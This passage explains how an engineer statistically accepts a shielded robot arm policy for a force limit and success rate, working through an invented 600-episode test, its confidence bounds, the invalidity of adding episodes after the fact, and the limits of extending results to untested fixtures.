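Engineers can combine simulated and physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs the same trials in both settings, estimates the average difference, and uses it to correct a larger set of simulated results. One experiment used 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulations. Adding simulations does not reduce the uncertainty in the measured difference. This is a serious limitation when violations are rare, because 60 pairs may not contain any.

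### An acceptance decision

In this invented example, an arm seats parts in six steel fixtures. Its contact force may exceed 50 newtons in at most 1% of episodes, and it must seat the part in at least 90% of episodes. The engineer wants 95% confidence in both and sets the pass rule before testing. The physical arm will run 600 episodes, 100 per fixture in random order, using the policy's mean action with the shield switched on. It passes if at most one episode exceeds 50 newtons and the lower confidence bound on its success rate is at least 90%.

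| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Parts seated | 558 of 600 |
| Episodes above 50 N | 1 |
| Mean cost (steps above 50 N per episode) | 0.005 |
| Highest force | 58 N |
| Episodes with a shield intervention | 27 |
| Violations during training, all in simulation | 1,940 |

One violation in 600 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.79% on the violation rate, and 558 successes give a lower bound of about 91% on the success rate. The engineer accepts the arm for these six fixtures, at the tested speed and with this shield. Because the shield intervened 27 times, the result doesn't cover the policy on its own. The training violations don't count against the arm because they damaged nothing.

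If two episodes had exceeded 50 newtons, the observed rate would be only 0.33%, but the upper bound would be 1.05%. The evidence would then be insufficient to show that the arm meets the requirement. It would not show that the arm breaks the requirement either, since that would take at least 11 violations in 600 episodes. Running 28 more episodes after seeing this result would make the bound invalid, even though two violations in 628 would otherwise pass.

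A better response is to run a larger test with fresh episodes. An arm with a true violation rate of 0.3% passes the 600-episode test only 46% of the time. If the test instead has 1,100 episodes and allows up to five violations, that arm passes 88% of the time, and an arm with a rate above 1% still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the factory wants to use the accepted arm with untested fixtures. The sample is then six fixtures, one of which had a violation. At 95% confidence, the arm could exceed 50 newtons at least once in 100 episodes on up to 58% of fixtures. The 600 episodes are not enough to accept the arm for new fixtures, so the factory uses it only with the original six until the engineer has tested it on many more fixtures.
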